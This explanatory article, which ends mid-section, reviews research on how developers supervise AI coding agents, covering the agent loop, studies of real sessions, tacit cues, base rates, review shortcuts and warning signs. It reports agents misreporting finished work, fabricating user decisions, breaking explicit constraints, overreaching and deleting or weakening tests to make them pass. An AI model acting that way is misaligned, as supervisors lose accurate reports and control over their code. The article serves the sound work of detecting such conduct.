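# How experienced developers spot misbehaving AI agents, and whether their cues can be tested and automated

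## What agents get wrong, and what a tacit cue is

A coding agent is an AI system that takes a programming task in ordinary language and works on it over many steps, reading files, running commands and editing code until it reports that it has finished. The supervisor is the person who sets the task and is responsible for the result. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use agents, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. Supervisors therefore review selectively, relying on signs that something has gone wrong, such as a run that drags on, an edit to a test file, or a claim of success without evidence. Much of this know-how is informal, which raises the practical questions of whether the signs really distinguish bad runs from good ones and whether software could detect them.

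Misbehaviour is agent conduct that the supervisor would object to if they saw it, such as breaking an instruction, going beyond the task, tampering with tests or misreporting results. This includes conduct that nobody sees, although most of the available figures come from cases that somebody saw.

### How an agent works through a session

A session starts with a request, which may be as short as "fix the failing tests". The harness, the software around the language model, combines the request with standing instructions and a list of tools, and sends the whole text to the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens next in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model either requests a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder, or writes a message to the user. After a tool call, the harness adds the output to the text and queries the model again.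 This cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model writes a message without requesting another tool, which returns control to the user. Everything from the user's message to that reply is one turn.

*How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's documentation for a rival agent, divides the same loop into gathering context, acting and verifying. To fix failing tests, the agent might run the test suite, read the errors, find and edit the relevant source files, and run the suite again. Some supervisors ask for a plan first, and Claude Code has a mode in which the agent explores the project and proposes a plan without editing the source files.

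The supervisor can see some stages of the process better than others. The supervisor wrote the request and can see all of it, but the agent can lose it. A model can take in a limited amount of text at once. When a long session nears that limit, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the session may get lost. The supervisor may then still see a rule on screen that is missing from the text the model works from.

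Users often stop an agent at its plan, which is short and readable. In *SWE-chat*, a collection of real sessions (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), the call that ends planning was the last tool call before the user broke in for 14.7% of interrupted turns, although it makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls.

Once the agent starts to act, its supervisor sees less of what it is doing. Codex receives the model's reasoning as a short summary and an encrypted block, so the supervisor can read at most the summary. Commands and their output scroll past. Whether the agent pauses for approval depends on its settings. In manual mode, Claude Code shows a permission prompt before it edits files or runs shell commands. In auto mode, now the default for interactive terminal sessions, a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones without asking the user. The agent may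 also delegate part of the work to a subagent, as it did in 48% of the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues examined. The main agent then receives a summary of the subagent's work without the tool calls, and has to base its own report on that summary.

The supervisor sees edits as a diff, the line-by-line list of changes, and test results as the output of a test command, if the agent ran one. The agent ends with a final report, a few sentences or a checklist in its own words. The messages, reasoning, commands and outputs together make up the trace, and Claude Code saves its record of each session as a plain text file. Few developers seem to check such records. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 56% of respondents inspected diffs, but only 20% logged or audited the agent's actions. Diffs don't show every action, since a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose a password,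 without changing any code.

A research agent runs on the same kind of loop, but it produces a finding. It might search the literature, write an analysis script, train a small model and hand over a table with a conclusion. Tests are less useful here because they can establish that the script runs but can hardly establish that the comparison was fair, and often nobody knows the right answer in advance. The supervisor has to judge choices recorded deep in the trace, such as which data the agent dropped or how many variants it tried before it reported one.

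### Honest error and misbehaviour

Agents also make honest errors, where they attempt the right task, stay within their limits and report what their evidence supports, but still get the wrong result. A supervisor reviewing the trace would find a bug but no misbehavior.

It can be hard to tell whether an agent's false report is a mistake or a fabrication. An agent that writes "all tests pass" may have misread a log, or it may never have run the tests. To count such reports in real sessions, the research lab Transluce checks whether the agent had any basis for the claim (*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, 2026). If the agent drew the wrong conclusion from some evidence, such as an exit code or a partial output, Transluce treats the claim as a mistake and does not rate it as severe. It treats the claim as fabrication if the trace contains no source for it at all.

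One of its examples is clear because the agent had no answers to misread. It had to interview a user about design decisions, but the question tool was broken, and all sixteen questions came back unanswered. The agent made a specific choice for each one and committed a file that recorded these choices as the user's decisions. Another example is less clear. An agent listed a new sidebar link under "Verified working", although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it. But the agent had written the code for the link, and the deployment had succeeded. Transluce counted this as overselling but marked it as a close call that could be judged differently a second time.

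The rule only works for someone who has the trace, because a misread log and an invented result look the same in the final report. The rule also doesn't show what happened inside the model, which matters little to a supervisor deciding whether to accept the work but matters more for predicting what the agent will do next.

### The study of 20,574 sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a broad inventory of what goes wrong in real use. It draws on 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories, dating from September 2024 to April 2026. Of the sessions, 14,789 came from public exports of SpecStory, a tool that saves chat histories, and 5,785 came from an early release of SWE-chat. Some involve agents inside a code editor, and others involve agents in a terminal, where developers tend to delegate larger pieces of work.

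The unit of the study is an episode, a breakdown that comes to light because the developer pushes back. A language model, GPT-5.4, read each session whole, because a complaint in turn 8 may make sense only in light of an instruction in turn 3. It wrote a record of every episode, with quotations and turn numbers. The first pass produced 29,896 records, and many were wrong. In some, the model had faulted an agent for conduct that the developer never minded. More often, it had drawn conclusions from things the log did not show, such as edits that may have happened outside the chat. A second pass removed the records that their own quotations did not support, which left 16,118. Two experts then checked a random 200 of these. Their checks gave an estimated precision of 0.93, meaning that about 93% of the records describe a genuine breakdown. Annotators also rated how completely the method had captured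 the valid episodes in 30 sessions, with an average score of 1.77 out of 2.

Seven forms cover almost all the episodes. An episode can take more than one form, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Form | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit constraint | 38.3% | The agent keeps changing login settings in ways that delete user accounts, after the developer has objected |
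| Misreading what the developer wants | 27.0% | The developer asks for pagination and gets infinite scrolling |
| Misreporting its own work | 22.6% | The agent declares ten of ten tasks complete, and the feature then fails on a missing database column |
| Faulty implementation | 17.8% | A new test expects the year 1961 where the existing code gives 1936 |
| Wrong diagnosis of the project | 11.6% | The agent blames stale settings for errors that are in the current code |
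| Going beyond the request | 10.2% | The developer asks why a slide is in landscape format, and the agent changes the format |
| Malformed command or tool call | 2.9% | The agent uses Bash syntax in a PowerShell window |

Broken constraints, overreach and false self-reports are misbehaviour in the ordinary sense. Faulty code, wrong diagnoses and malformed commands are mostly honest mistakes. Misread intent falls in between, because in 44% of those episodes the developer's request left something unspecified and the agent guessed wrong.

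The cause of a failure is harder to establish than its form. Tang and colleagues attribute 74% of the broken constraints to a simple failure to follow a clear instruction, a label they use when the log shows no more specific reason. Their two human experts agreed with each other on causes only 65% of the time. The cause often doesn't matter to the supervisor, because the agent has broken the rule whether it lost the rule when the harness summarised the session or still had it in context.

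In 90.5% of episodes, the developer lost trust in the agent or spent extra effort reading, correcting and repeating, but the project suffered no damage. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to undo. Eleven episodes, or 0.07%, caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as rewriting a project's version history and deleting uncommitted work. These figures are approximate, because the model that labelled the episodes matched the experts on severity in only 64% of a sample of 100. A second model distinguished wasted effort from reversible damage differently, but both models classified fewer than 2% of episodes as causing damage that was hard to reverse.

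The developers are also part of the reason the damage is low. Only 9.3% of the episodes show a resolution in the log. In 91.5% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 3.0% it corrected itself unprompted.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell. Broken constraints and false self-reports made up a growing share of episodes, while the shares of faulty implementations, wrong diagnoses and overreach fell. The evidence for an increase is stronger for broken constraints, whose share rose in editor and terminal sessions taken separately. The share of false self-reports also rose in both settings, but neither rise is statistically significant on its own. Part of the overall increase may come from the growing number of terminal sessions, where false self-reports are more common (27% of episodes, against 20% in editors).

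A growing share of a shrinking total changes what a supervisor should look for, even if agents break no more rules than before. A bug often causes a failed build or a crash, whereas a false report of success reads just like a true one. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code more than obeying stated limits or reporting honestly, which are harder to measure. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said they often encountered agents that claimed to be finished when parts were missing or broken.

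### How often users interrupt and push back

SWE-chat shows how often users correct agents in everyday use. Its sessions come from developers who installed Entire.io, a tool that logs agent sessions and links them to the code the developers finally commit. By September 2026 the dataset held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories, with over 229,000 user prompts. Baumann and colleagues measured objections in the Claude Code sessions, which make up about 69% of the data. Users interrupted the agent while it was working in 4.5% of turns and pushed back after it had finished in 45.7%, for a total of 50.2%. The agent stopped to ask the user a question in only about 3% of turns. Tang and colleagues quote 5% for interruptions and 41% for pushback, from the first release in April 2026, which had less than a third as many sessions.

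Pushback here includes corrections, rejections and reports that something does not work. Some corrections come from developers who changed their minds about what they want, so part of the 46% is ordinary steering with nobody at fault. The figure is also rough because a small language model assigned the labels, and it agreed with human experts on whether a prompt was pushback in 79 of 100 test cases.

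Tang and colleagues' stricter count is far lower, at about one validated episode per twenty user turns in terminal sessions and one per eight in editor sessions. Repetition probably explains some of the gap, since a developer who complains five times about one broken rule adds five turns to the first measure and perhaps one episode to the second. The two studies are also not independent, because both include the early SWE-chat sessions.

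SWE-chat's sample is also skewed. Its contributors are early adopters who work in public, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own repository. When a developer abandons an agent's work altogether, the log never reaches the dataset, so some of the worst sessions may be missing.

### What a count of objections leaves out

Both datasets capture only what developers noticed and chose to complain about. If an agent weakens a test and nobody notices, or a developer fixes a bug by hand without comment, the method of Tang and colleagues records no episode. They point out that some kinds of error are missed more often than others. Developers tend to object to broken rules and overreach, but they often fix small coding errors silently. So the 38% for broken constraints is probably too high relative to the 18% for faulty implementations.

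It is hard to say how many agent mistakes users leave unmentioned, but evidence from chatbot conversations suggests that it is a lot. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had a language model label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 79% of the conversations that contained a failure, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Many of these users had sent a single message and left. Among conversations with several user messages, which are closer to agent sessions, the share was 50%. The chats were with much older models, so the percentages do not carry over to coding agents, but the reasons for silence may well apply, such as a user not realizing that an answer is wrong.

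In a laboratory experiment, *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people Python tasks to complete with a coding agent that sometimes delivered code with a hidden defect. The defective code passed the checks participants could run, but the instructions had warned them that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. People this confident have no reason to push back, so a study of chat logs would count most of those sessions as free of problems.

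### Tacit knowledge, cues and reassurance shortcuts

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, used the term tacit knowledge for what people can do reliably but have not put into words. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he observed that we can know more than we can tell. In his example, a person can pick out a familiar face among thousands but usually cannot say by which features. The right method can still bring out some of this knowledge. Polanyi mentions a police method in which witnesses who could not describe a face could often choose its nose, mouth and eyes from a large stock of pictures.

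Supervising agents plausibly involves a good deal of such knowledge. A cue is an observable sign that makes a supervisor suspect misbehaviour. Some cues are explicit, as when a team has a rule that any edit to a test file needs a second look. A tacit cue is one that the supervisor reacts to without having put it into words. For example, a developer might ask for a one-line fix, watch the agent open its ninth file and press Escape. If a colleague asks why, she may only be able to say that it felt off. She was probably reacting to the mismatch between a small request and a wide search. A tacit cue like this can be tested because anyone can count the opened files in the trace, even though her feeling is private.

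Unlike a cue, a reassurance shortcut is a rule of thumb that lets a supervisor stop checking, such as "the tests pass, so the code is right". That shortcut failed by design in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, where every hidden defect passed the checks. Nobody can supervise agents without shortcuts, and a sound one saves hours. But a poor shortcut is harder to notice than a poor cue. A supervisor who follows a poor cue loses a few minutes checking harmless work and discovers the mistake, while one who relies on a poor shortcut stops looking and gets no sign that there was more to find.

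### Hit rate, false alarm rate and base rate

Judging a cue requires three numbers. The hit rate is the share of cases of misbehaviour that the cue flags. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The base rate is the share of all cases examined that involve misbehaviour.

The base rate of serious misbehaviour can be low. Transluce found severe overselling in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 sessions contain misbehaviour, and that the cue is an unrequested edit to a test file.

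| | Misbehaviour | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue present | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Cue absent | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The cue's hit rate is 16 out of 20, or 80%, and its false alarm rate is 98 out of 980, or 10%. A supervisor who follows up all 114 alarms will still find misbehaviour behind only 16 of them, about 14%, because harmless sessions far outnumber misbehaving ones. If the base rate were 20%, the same cue would raise 240 alarms in the same number of sessions, and 160 of them, two thirds, would be real.

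Like that 14%, the precision of 0.93 in the study of 20,574 sessions is the share of flagged records that were genuine. The developers' own hit rate can't be calculated from those logs, because the logs omit misbehaviour that drew no objection. It can be calculated for the laboratory study, where the experimenters planted 71 defects and participants fixed 28 of them, or 39%. Calculating the matching false alarm rate would require knowing how often participants suspected the agent's code in tasks where it was correct.

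## How experienced developers divide their attention

A supervisor who cannot check everything has to choose what to check and when. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they make these choices. The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and lasted about an hour each. All 17 developers used agents for professional work at least weekly, 12 of them daily, and 13 had been programming for seven years or more. The three researchers work at Microsoft, and so did 12 of the participants, though on separate teams. The researchers had not planned to draw so heavily on Microsoft, but developers at other companies hesitated to take part because of confidentiality agreements and competition between firms.

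In interviews, the researchers asked developers what they did before, during and after an agent's run, then sorted the answers into four forms of oversight: limits set beforehand, joint planning, watching during the run, and review afterwards. They note that this order partly mirrors their questions. They recorded what developers said they did, but did not count the errors each habit caught or missed.

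### Limits and plans

Some oversight happens before the agent starts work. A supervisor can change the agent's settings, list things it must never delete, or keep a file of standing instructions in the project. One participant called that file "the most important asset" and revised it constantly. Another had barely changed the settings. Several felt they had little control over the agent, partly because they put their instructions into individual prompts and seldom used the standing file. One used an agent that another team had set up, and he didn't think he could choose the model.

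Participants put more effort into planning. The developer and the agent draft a plan together, the developer questions choices such as the number of classes or the folder layout, and they split the work into pieces small enough to test separately. One man learned to do this after letting an agent work freely. It made an important technical decision in one part of the project, forgot it hours later and decided differently in another part. When an agent repeatedly misunderstood what another participant wanted, he wrote the few crucial lines himself and gave them to the agent.

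The hard part of planning an agent's work is knowing how much to spell out. Experienced programmers take requirements such as security and maintainability for granted, and an agent may ignore them unless the plan mentions them. But spelling out every requirement can take longer than writing the code by hand.

Other developers also kept the steps small when researchers watched them work. Between August and October 2025, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, observed 13 professionals with 3 to 25 years of experience for 45 minutes each, and surveyed another 99. The typical observed developer had the agent carry out 1.8 steps per prompt. Two had plans of 70 steps or more, but never let the agent execute more than six at a time. In the survey, 28 respondents described agents as suitable for following a well-defined plan, and two described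 them as unsuitable. For complex tasks, three described agents as suitable and 16 as unsuitable, despite being recruited through AI-related software projects, where enthusiasts are common.

There is some evidence that developers succeed more often when they give an agent work in small steps. Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Tools*, watched 19 developers use the agent in Cursor, a code editor, on 33 unresolved issues (bug reports and feature requests) from open-source projects the developers had contributed to. Those who handed over the whole issue at once succeeded on 38% of their issues, while those who gave the agent one subtask at a time succeeded on 83%.

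Splitting the work may not fully explain the higher success rate, because the developers who did so also read existing code on more of their issues (83% against 60%). However, one participant reported handing over whole issues when they were well contained and guiding the agent through sprawling ones. If others did the same, the one-shot approach did worse despite being used on easier issues. The study defined success as the developer being satisfied with the patch, so unnoticed defects would not have counted against either approach.

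### Why few of them watch the agent work

The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely followed a run as it happened. Most never deliberately read the agent's reasoning, and the few who looked at logs only glanced at them.

The researchers hypothesize that good planning had made watching unnecessary. On production software, participants delegated small, well-bounded tasks that typically took the agent between a few dozen seconds and a minute. Waiting for such a run to end and checking a small result is easier than reading a log as it scrolls past. Runs this short are normal elsewhere too, and in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds.

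The interviews suggest two further reasons. One participant estimated that the agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time and sounded confident even then, which makes its running commentary unreliable. Another found that once an agent had gone wrong, correcting it did not help, so he had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. If a developer has to restart anyway, spotting the error half a minute earlier gains little. Some participants relied instead on indirect signs, such as an unusually long run.

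*Sharp Tools* seems to contradict this. Kumar and colleagues found that participants followed the agent live for 84% of prompts, but that figure probably overstates how closely a regular user watches on an ordinary working day. Their label also covers waiting, and one participant reported waiting for the agent to finish to see the changes clearly. Most of the 19 participants had never used such an agent before. They were also thinking aloud while remotely controlling a researcher's computer, so they had little else to do.

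For 23% of prompts, watching the agent live was the only check the developer made. Developers stopped the agent early in 39% of responses in which it took more than three actions, compared with 9% of shorter ones. One participant, who knew the project well, inferred from a slow test run that the tests were failing before the agent discovered it. In the study by Huang and colleagues, four of the 13 developers monitored the agent's thinking and stepped in when they saw a need.

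The case for not watching an agent while it works depends on runs being short, and some are getting longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns in Claude Code went from under 25 minutes to over 45. A mistake in the first minute of such a run can affect everything that follows. The interview participants' longer runs were mostly prototypes, which they also scrutinised less. That is sensible for a demo that nobody will depend on, but it left these developers with little practice in supervising long runs that mattered.

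### Four shortcuts for reviewing the result

Participants talked most about reviewing code after the run, which is slow because they didn't write it. One developer with over ten years of experience spent quite a while working out how the agent's code fitted together just to change a font size. Corrections make review longer, since an agent asked to fix one thing may change others, and the developer then feels obliged to reread everything.

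Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four heuristics that participants used to reduce this load, all of them reassurance shortcuts. The researchers at first disagreed about whether the heuristics were risky or a way of coping, but eventually agreed that they were imperfect but necessary.

**Some developers check the plan instead of the work.** Five participants treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it then did. One of them reads the plan, objects to whatever he dislikes and ignores the steps that follow: "I don't care what it does in between." A plan is much quicker to read than the resulting code, but checking only the plan works only if the plan is sound and the agent follows it, and agents often stray. Broken constraints were the most common form of breakdown in the 20,574 sessions that Tang and colleagues studied. Eight of the 13 developers observed by Huang and colleagues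 mentioned that agents might do more than they asked, such as creating extra files, rewriting whole sections or installing unnecessary packages. A developer who reads only the plan won't see these additions. One of the five who relied on plans, the man whose agent had forgotten its own decisions, responded by writing more detailed specifications, which help only as long as the agent remembers them.

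Developers can check an agent's code through its test results, which take less time to read than the code and show where to look when a test fails. One participant agrees on the test cases with the agent, then has it run them and show him the results. He is assuming that the tests cover what he cares about, that the agent has not weakened them, and that the results are real. The first assumption can fail even when the agent is honest, because an agent that misunderstands a requirement may build the same misunderstanding into a test, and the faulty code will then pass. Some things are also awkward to test automatically, and the developers in the field study still tested user interfaces, databases and remote applications by hand. Several interview participants recognised that test results are only as reliable as the tests, but a supervisor can know this and still not know which test is missing.

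**Skimming catches some problems.** Before submitting code, one participant skims the method signatures (the lines that give each function's name and inputs) and asks the agent about any that seem out of place. Another spot-checks whether the agent has overlooked important files. These quick checks can catch a superfluous function or a missing file, but they will miss a wrong comparison inside a function with a sensible name.

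The first of these men also skims the agent's explanations to see whether its work matches its stated reasons. This exposes mismatches between the two, but it can miss a misread task, because the explanation and the work may both follow from the same misreading. For large changes, the second man asks the agent to trace the code and diagram how data flows through it, which he finds useful for checking whether the main components connect properly. But the agent also produces the diagram, so it could leave out the same thing as the code.

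Skimming can also fail because there is too much text. In *Sharp Tools*, one participant overlooked a documentation link in a wordy reply and searched the web for it.

**Developers trust the agent with unfamiliar languages and libraries.** One participant said that she usually had to trust the model about a software library she didn't know. Another had released a feature written in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," he said. This shortcut saves the most time, perhaps weeks of learning, and it is often reasonable to assume that the agent knows more about Go than a beginner does. But a beginner cannot tell when that assumption is wrong. Developers notice odd code by comparing it with the ordinary code they have seen, and a beginner has seen so little that reading every line mostly shows only that the code looks plausible.

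One participant gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is weaker evidence if the agents tend to make the same mistakes. If each gets one question in ten wrong and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on only one question in a hundred. But if they get the same questions wrong, both will be wrong on one in ten, and the second agent adds no protection. Models trained on much the same public code probably fall between these two cases.

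Developers working outside their field can still judge what an agent does, even when they cannot judge its code. Three developers in the study by Huang and colleagues were in this position and let the agent lead the work. They did not necessarily read its code, but they watched its decisions and the running program closely and sceptically. Two rejected packages that the agent tried to install, and the third used a debugger to track down faults. A researcher was watching, which may have made them more careful than usual.

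### Every line or none

Participants in the Microsoft interviews disagreed most sharply about whether a person needs to read the code at all. "I read every single line. I approve every single line," said one developer with more than ten years of experience. He said his colleagues make decisions that rely on him knowing exactly how his code works, and he would have nothing to tell them in a meeting if only the agent knew.

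Another equally experienced developer could imagine never opening the code, though he didn't claim to work that way already. People would review the test cases and take full responsibility for them. If the tests captured everything that the product manager or designer wanted, he said, "we can treat the source folder as a complete black box". When requirements changed, the team would update the tests and have the AI regenerate the rest.

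Both men want a person to answer for the software, but one wants that person to know the code and the other wants them to know the tests. A supervisor who reads every line may notice problems that the tests don't cover, such as a needless dependency or a security hole. But the work grows with every line the agent writes, and most of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said that line-by-line review could not keep up. Testing scales much better, because a computer can rerun the tests after each change. But the tests would have to state every requirement, including those that experienced programmers never think to write down. That may be feasible for a small function with clear inputs and outputs, but it seems very unlikely for an old system with many interlocking parts.

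How closely developers read an agent's code depends on what they are building and how well they know it. The man who reads every line applied that rule only to "serious software engineering". Another participant sometimes reviewed agents' changes to existing systems more strictly than a colleague's, while a third was happy to let the agent work unchecked on a prototype. In the field study, all nine developers who used agents for work within their own expertise carefully reviewed every change. Another developer, who was restructuring code he did not know, wrote the changes himself while the agent explained the architecture. Survey respondents said they modified the agent's code about half the time on average, and none suggested that agents could replace human decision-making.

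Writing some of the code may also help in a way that checking alone does not. In *Sharp Tools*, developers succeeded on 11 of the 14 issues where they wrote some code by hand, and on 5 of the 15 where they wrote none. Manual debugging and testing made no such difference. Developers succeeded on 10 of the 19 issues where they did it, and on 6 of the 10 where they did not. These numbers are small, and some developers may have written code by hand because they were already close to a solution. But people plausibly understand a change better after writing part of it.

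### What changes with experience

Interviews and observations cover a few dozen people. In February 2026, Anthropic published usage data from Claude Code on a much larger scale. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

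Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise differently as they gain experience. Newcomers approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This fits the interviews, in which developers moved their effort away from individual steps. If the explanation is right, auto-approval alone is a poor sign of neglect.

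But the figures have other possible explanations. A user who receives a permission prompt can refuse the action, so newcomers may correct the agent just as often without interrupting it. The data covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who completed 750 sessions by February was an exceptionally heavy user and may have trusted the agent more from the start. Manual approval was also the default at the time, and Anthropic acknowledges that part of the rise may come from people configuring the product to suit their preferences.

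An interruption also doesn't always mean that the user has caught a mistake. Anthropic had its model Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of cases the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had already received enough help (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed the requirements (5%). The higher interruption rate among experienced users shows that at least some of them watch the agent, but not how much they notice. Nobody can tell from the logs whether they were watching during the 91% of turns they didn't interrupt.

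Humans were also less involved in harder tasks. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of the actions that agents built on its models by other companies took on the simplest tasks, and in 67% on highly complex ones. One likely reason is that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many. Anthropic's own staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 to 3.3 times in December, while Claude Code's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled. They may have intervened less simply because the agent needed less help.

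The February figures describe people who had to switch permission prompts off themselves. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default on several plans, partly because users were already approving 97% of prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most users therefore no longer face quite the same choice.

Experience may also change what developers read. Three of the developers in *Sharp Tools* had used Cursor before. They read the diffs about as often as the other developers did, but they looked at the agent's explanations after only 18% of the responses that changed code, compared with 35% for the others. Three people are too few to settle the matter, but they gave relatively more of their attention to diffs, which are harder for an agent to embellish than explanations.

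### How far developers say they trust the output

Surveys can show how common these attitudes are among developers in general. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026*, a yearly poll by the question-and-answer site for programmers, drew 30,903 responses, and 14,304 of the respondents answered a question about how much they trust the output of AI tools or agents in their work.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
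| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not for important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow reports that more than 87% of respondents express some trust in AI, and calls this a huge increase from 31% the year before. The total is a weak measure of confidence because it combines four answers, three of which come with a condition. Only 6.6% of respondents trust AI with important decisions.

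The most common answer, trusting output that is easy to verify, is ambiguous. Some developers who give it may check such output every time, while others may never check it because they know they easily could. The two groups would catch very different numbers of errors.

Developers use AI in ways that fit the caution they express. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI use it to generate code in areas they know and 61% to debug, but only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot production systems. A supervisor is most likely to notice something odd in familiar code, and a mistake there usually does less immediate harm than one in a live system.

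The respondents do not represent all developers. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) points out that anyone can answer the survey, and that regular Stack Overflow visitors are the most likely to hear about it because the site advertises it mostly through its own channels. The trust question covers chatbots and coding assistants as well as agents, and a developer may well trust a short answer on a familiar subject more than an hour of an agent's unsupervised work.

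## Warning signs while an agent is working

The clearest first-hand list of warning signs in a running agent comes from Kent Beck, a programmer known for test-driven development, in which each piece of code starts with a failing test. His *Augmented Coding* recounts about four weeks of working with an agent to build a B+ tree, a data structure common in databases. The three signs he lists are loops, functionality he hadn't asked for, and any indication that the agent was cheating, for example by disabling or deleting tests.

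Beck's first two attempts became so complex that the agent stalled. On the third, he followed its intermediate results more closely, ready to stop unproductive work. He gave the agent standing instructions to write one test at a time and only enough code to make it pass, so anything extra was easy to notice. A developer who asks for a whole feature at once has a much vaguer idea of what the agent should be doing at any moment.

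Other developers become suspicious when the agent forgets an earlier decision or starts editing before it has read the relevant files. Some developers in the Microsoft interviews also became suspicious when a run took unusually long.

*Vibe Coding Failure Patterns and Solutions* (Kim and Yegge, 2025) sorts warning signs by how quickly they appear. Within seconds or minutes, an agent may forget an instruction, drift from the task or keep adding logging code without fixing the bug. Over hours or days, it may lose track of earlier work and solve the same problems again. Over weeks or months, whole branches of a project may disappear. These groups help a supervisor decide what to look for at a glance and what to check at the end of the week, but they are loose, because an agent can delete a branch with one command and nobody may notice for weeks. The guide also gives no figures on how common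 each pattern is.

### Repeating the same attempt

When an agent is stuck in a loop, the supervisor sees the same command, edit or error repeat. Sometimes the agent loops because it has skipped a step that would have changed the result. In one example from *DeLoop* (2026), an agent had one tool to find an unvisited server and another to mark it as visited. It searched three times without marking anything and got the same server each time. A coding agent may misdiagnose a problem and keep repairing something that isn't broken. Its failed attempts also stay in the model's context, which may make similar attempts more likely.

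Repetition is often harmless. For example, an agent that runs the test suite after every edit issues the same command many times. *DeLoop* therefore counts a repeated call as a loop only if it also returns the same result. This rule avoids flagging an agent whose tests fail differently each time, but it still flags one that is waiting for a slow build and keeps getting "still running".

Some agent software already checks for loops. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) sends the agent a reminder after five identical calls in a row and ends the run after eight identical failures. Reading a long file page by page doesn't trigger the check, because each call requests different lines, but neither does retrying the same bad fix in slightly different words. To catch such cases, *TokenEconomizer* (2026) has a language model judge whether the failures are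 changing, the problem is narrowing or the agent is exploring new hypotheses. A supervisor can make a similar check by comparing the latest error message with the previous one.

Loops are fairly common in professional use. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used language-model classifiers to check almost 43,000 agent runs at Meta and found loops in 5.2% of them. Its signs of a loop include three or more similar tool calls in a row and repeated edits to the same file. The rate was higher with Claude Opus 4.5, the more capable model, than with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (3.6% versus 2.2%).

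Runs in which an agent repeats steps often fail. On three sets of tasks unrelated to coding, *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) found that 30 of 44, 61 of 64 and 44 of 51 such runs failed. The other 24 succeeded, so it makes more sense to check a looping run than to give up on it.

Whether an agent changes course seems to matter more than whether it makes mistakes. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 runs of agents carrying out command-line tasks, and 71% of the successful runs contained at least one error. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, and failed attempts took 12. Visible error signals were about equally common in successful and failed runs, but the agent responded in time to at least one of them in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones. The annotators made these judgements with the whole run in front of them, which is easier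 than making them live.

### Adding things nobody asked for

Agents sometimes do work that nobody requested, such as creating new files, adding extra packages or editing unrelated parts of the project. Beck treats this as a warning even when the addition is a reasonable next step. One good reason is that the agent has made decisions the developer hasn't seen, and its later work will build on them.

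An agent that overreaches may simply have misunderstood the request. Tang and colleagues found that in 39% of the episodes of overreach, the agent also misread what the developer wanted. Sometimes it took a question about the code as permission to change it, and other times it expanded a narrow task by adding infrastructure or redesigning part of the project.

But a small request sometimes requires edits to many files. Renaming a function means editing every file that calls it, and a bug that appears in one file may have its cause in another. The supervisor can't distinguish these edits from overreach by looking only at the list of edited files, and has to check whether the requested change would work without the extra edits.

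At Meta, Nanda and colleagues found unrequested changes in 6.6% of runs and failures to follow instructions in 16%. These figures are approximate because the researchers required only that at least 80% of a classifier's alarms be correct. Both problems were less common with Opus 4.5 than with Sonnet 4.5, although loops were more common with Opus. A supervisor who switches models may therefore need to watch for different problems.

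### Disabling or deleting tests

An agent told to make the tests pass can fix the code or weaken the tests, and both produce a passing result. During the run, the supervisor may see the agent delete a test, mark one to be skipped or change a test's expected value.

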